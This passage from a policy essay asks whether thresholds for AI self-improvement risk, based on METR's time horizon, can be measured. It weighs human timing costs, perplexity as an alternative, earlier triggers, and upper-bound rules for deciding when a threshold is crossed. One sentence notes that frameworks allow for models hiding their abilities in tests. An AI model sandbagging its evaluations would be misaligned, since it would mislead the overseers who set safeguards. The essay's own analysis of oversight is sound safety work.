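### Whether anyone could measure it

One objection is that so much detail would make the threshold impossible to measure. One person working 100 focused hours a month would need 26 months to finish a 2,640-hour task. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months would grow almost a hundredfold. Three attempts at the task would cost $792,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Even for tasks of eight hours or more, METR had only five measured human times in January 2026.

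Simpler thresholds avoid some of this work. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a threshold that requires only that METR's 50% horizon reach two months, as evaluated by an independent body. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared thresholds on *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Developers can compute perplexity without timing people.

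But leaving the details out only postpones the choices until a developer may have a finished model and a strong reason to prefer the lenient reading. A horizon of two months is 334 hours by METR's convention, but 1,460 if someone counts clock time. The second figure is about two doublings, or eight and a half months, further away. One added phrase would settle this without making the horizon harder to measure. The same is true of specifying whether the hours are focused or paid, and whether the work is done by one person or five.

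Perplexity is precise, but it doesn't measure what a system can do on its own. To decide which value is dangerous, a developer would have to test systems near that value on real tasks. The developer would still have to choose a unit, such as person-hours or calendar time, to describe the tasks in those "other evaluations".

An independent evaluator helps less if outsiders can't see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. With a precise threshold, they would at least know which question METR had answered.

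The objection is right that evaluators can't time people on enough very long tasks, and rewording the threshold won't change that. A developer could set an earlier trigger to leave time for an evaluation and for new safeguards. If the evaluation took 11 weeks and the safeguards six months, the trigger would have to be about two doublings below the danger level, or around 600 hours in the example. That is still much longer than any task METR has timed people on.

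The threshold could instead specify what happens when measurements can no longer show whether a model has crossed it. For instance, a developer could treat it as crossed once evaluators can no longer rule that out. METR already reasons from an upper bound when it argues that a model is safe, and OpenAI's framework allows a conservative upper bound for models that may be hiding their abilities in tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best estimate was under five hours and the upper end of the confidence interval was over 20. Under this rule, the model would have crossed a 20-hour threshold about eight months before best estimates reached 20 hours. A developer that considers eight months too early could shorten the gap by paying for more timed attempts at long tasks, which would narrow the interval.
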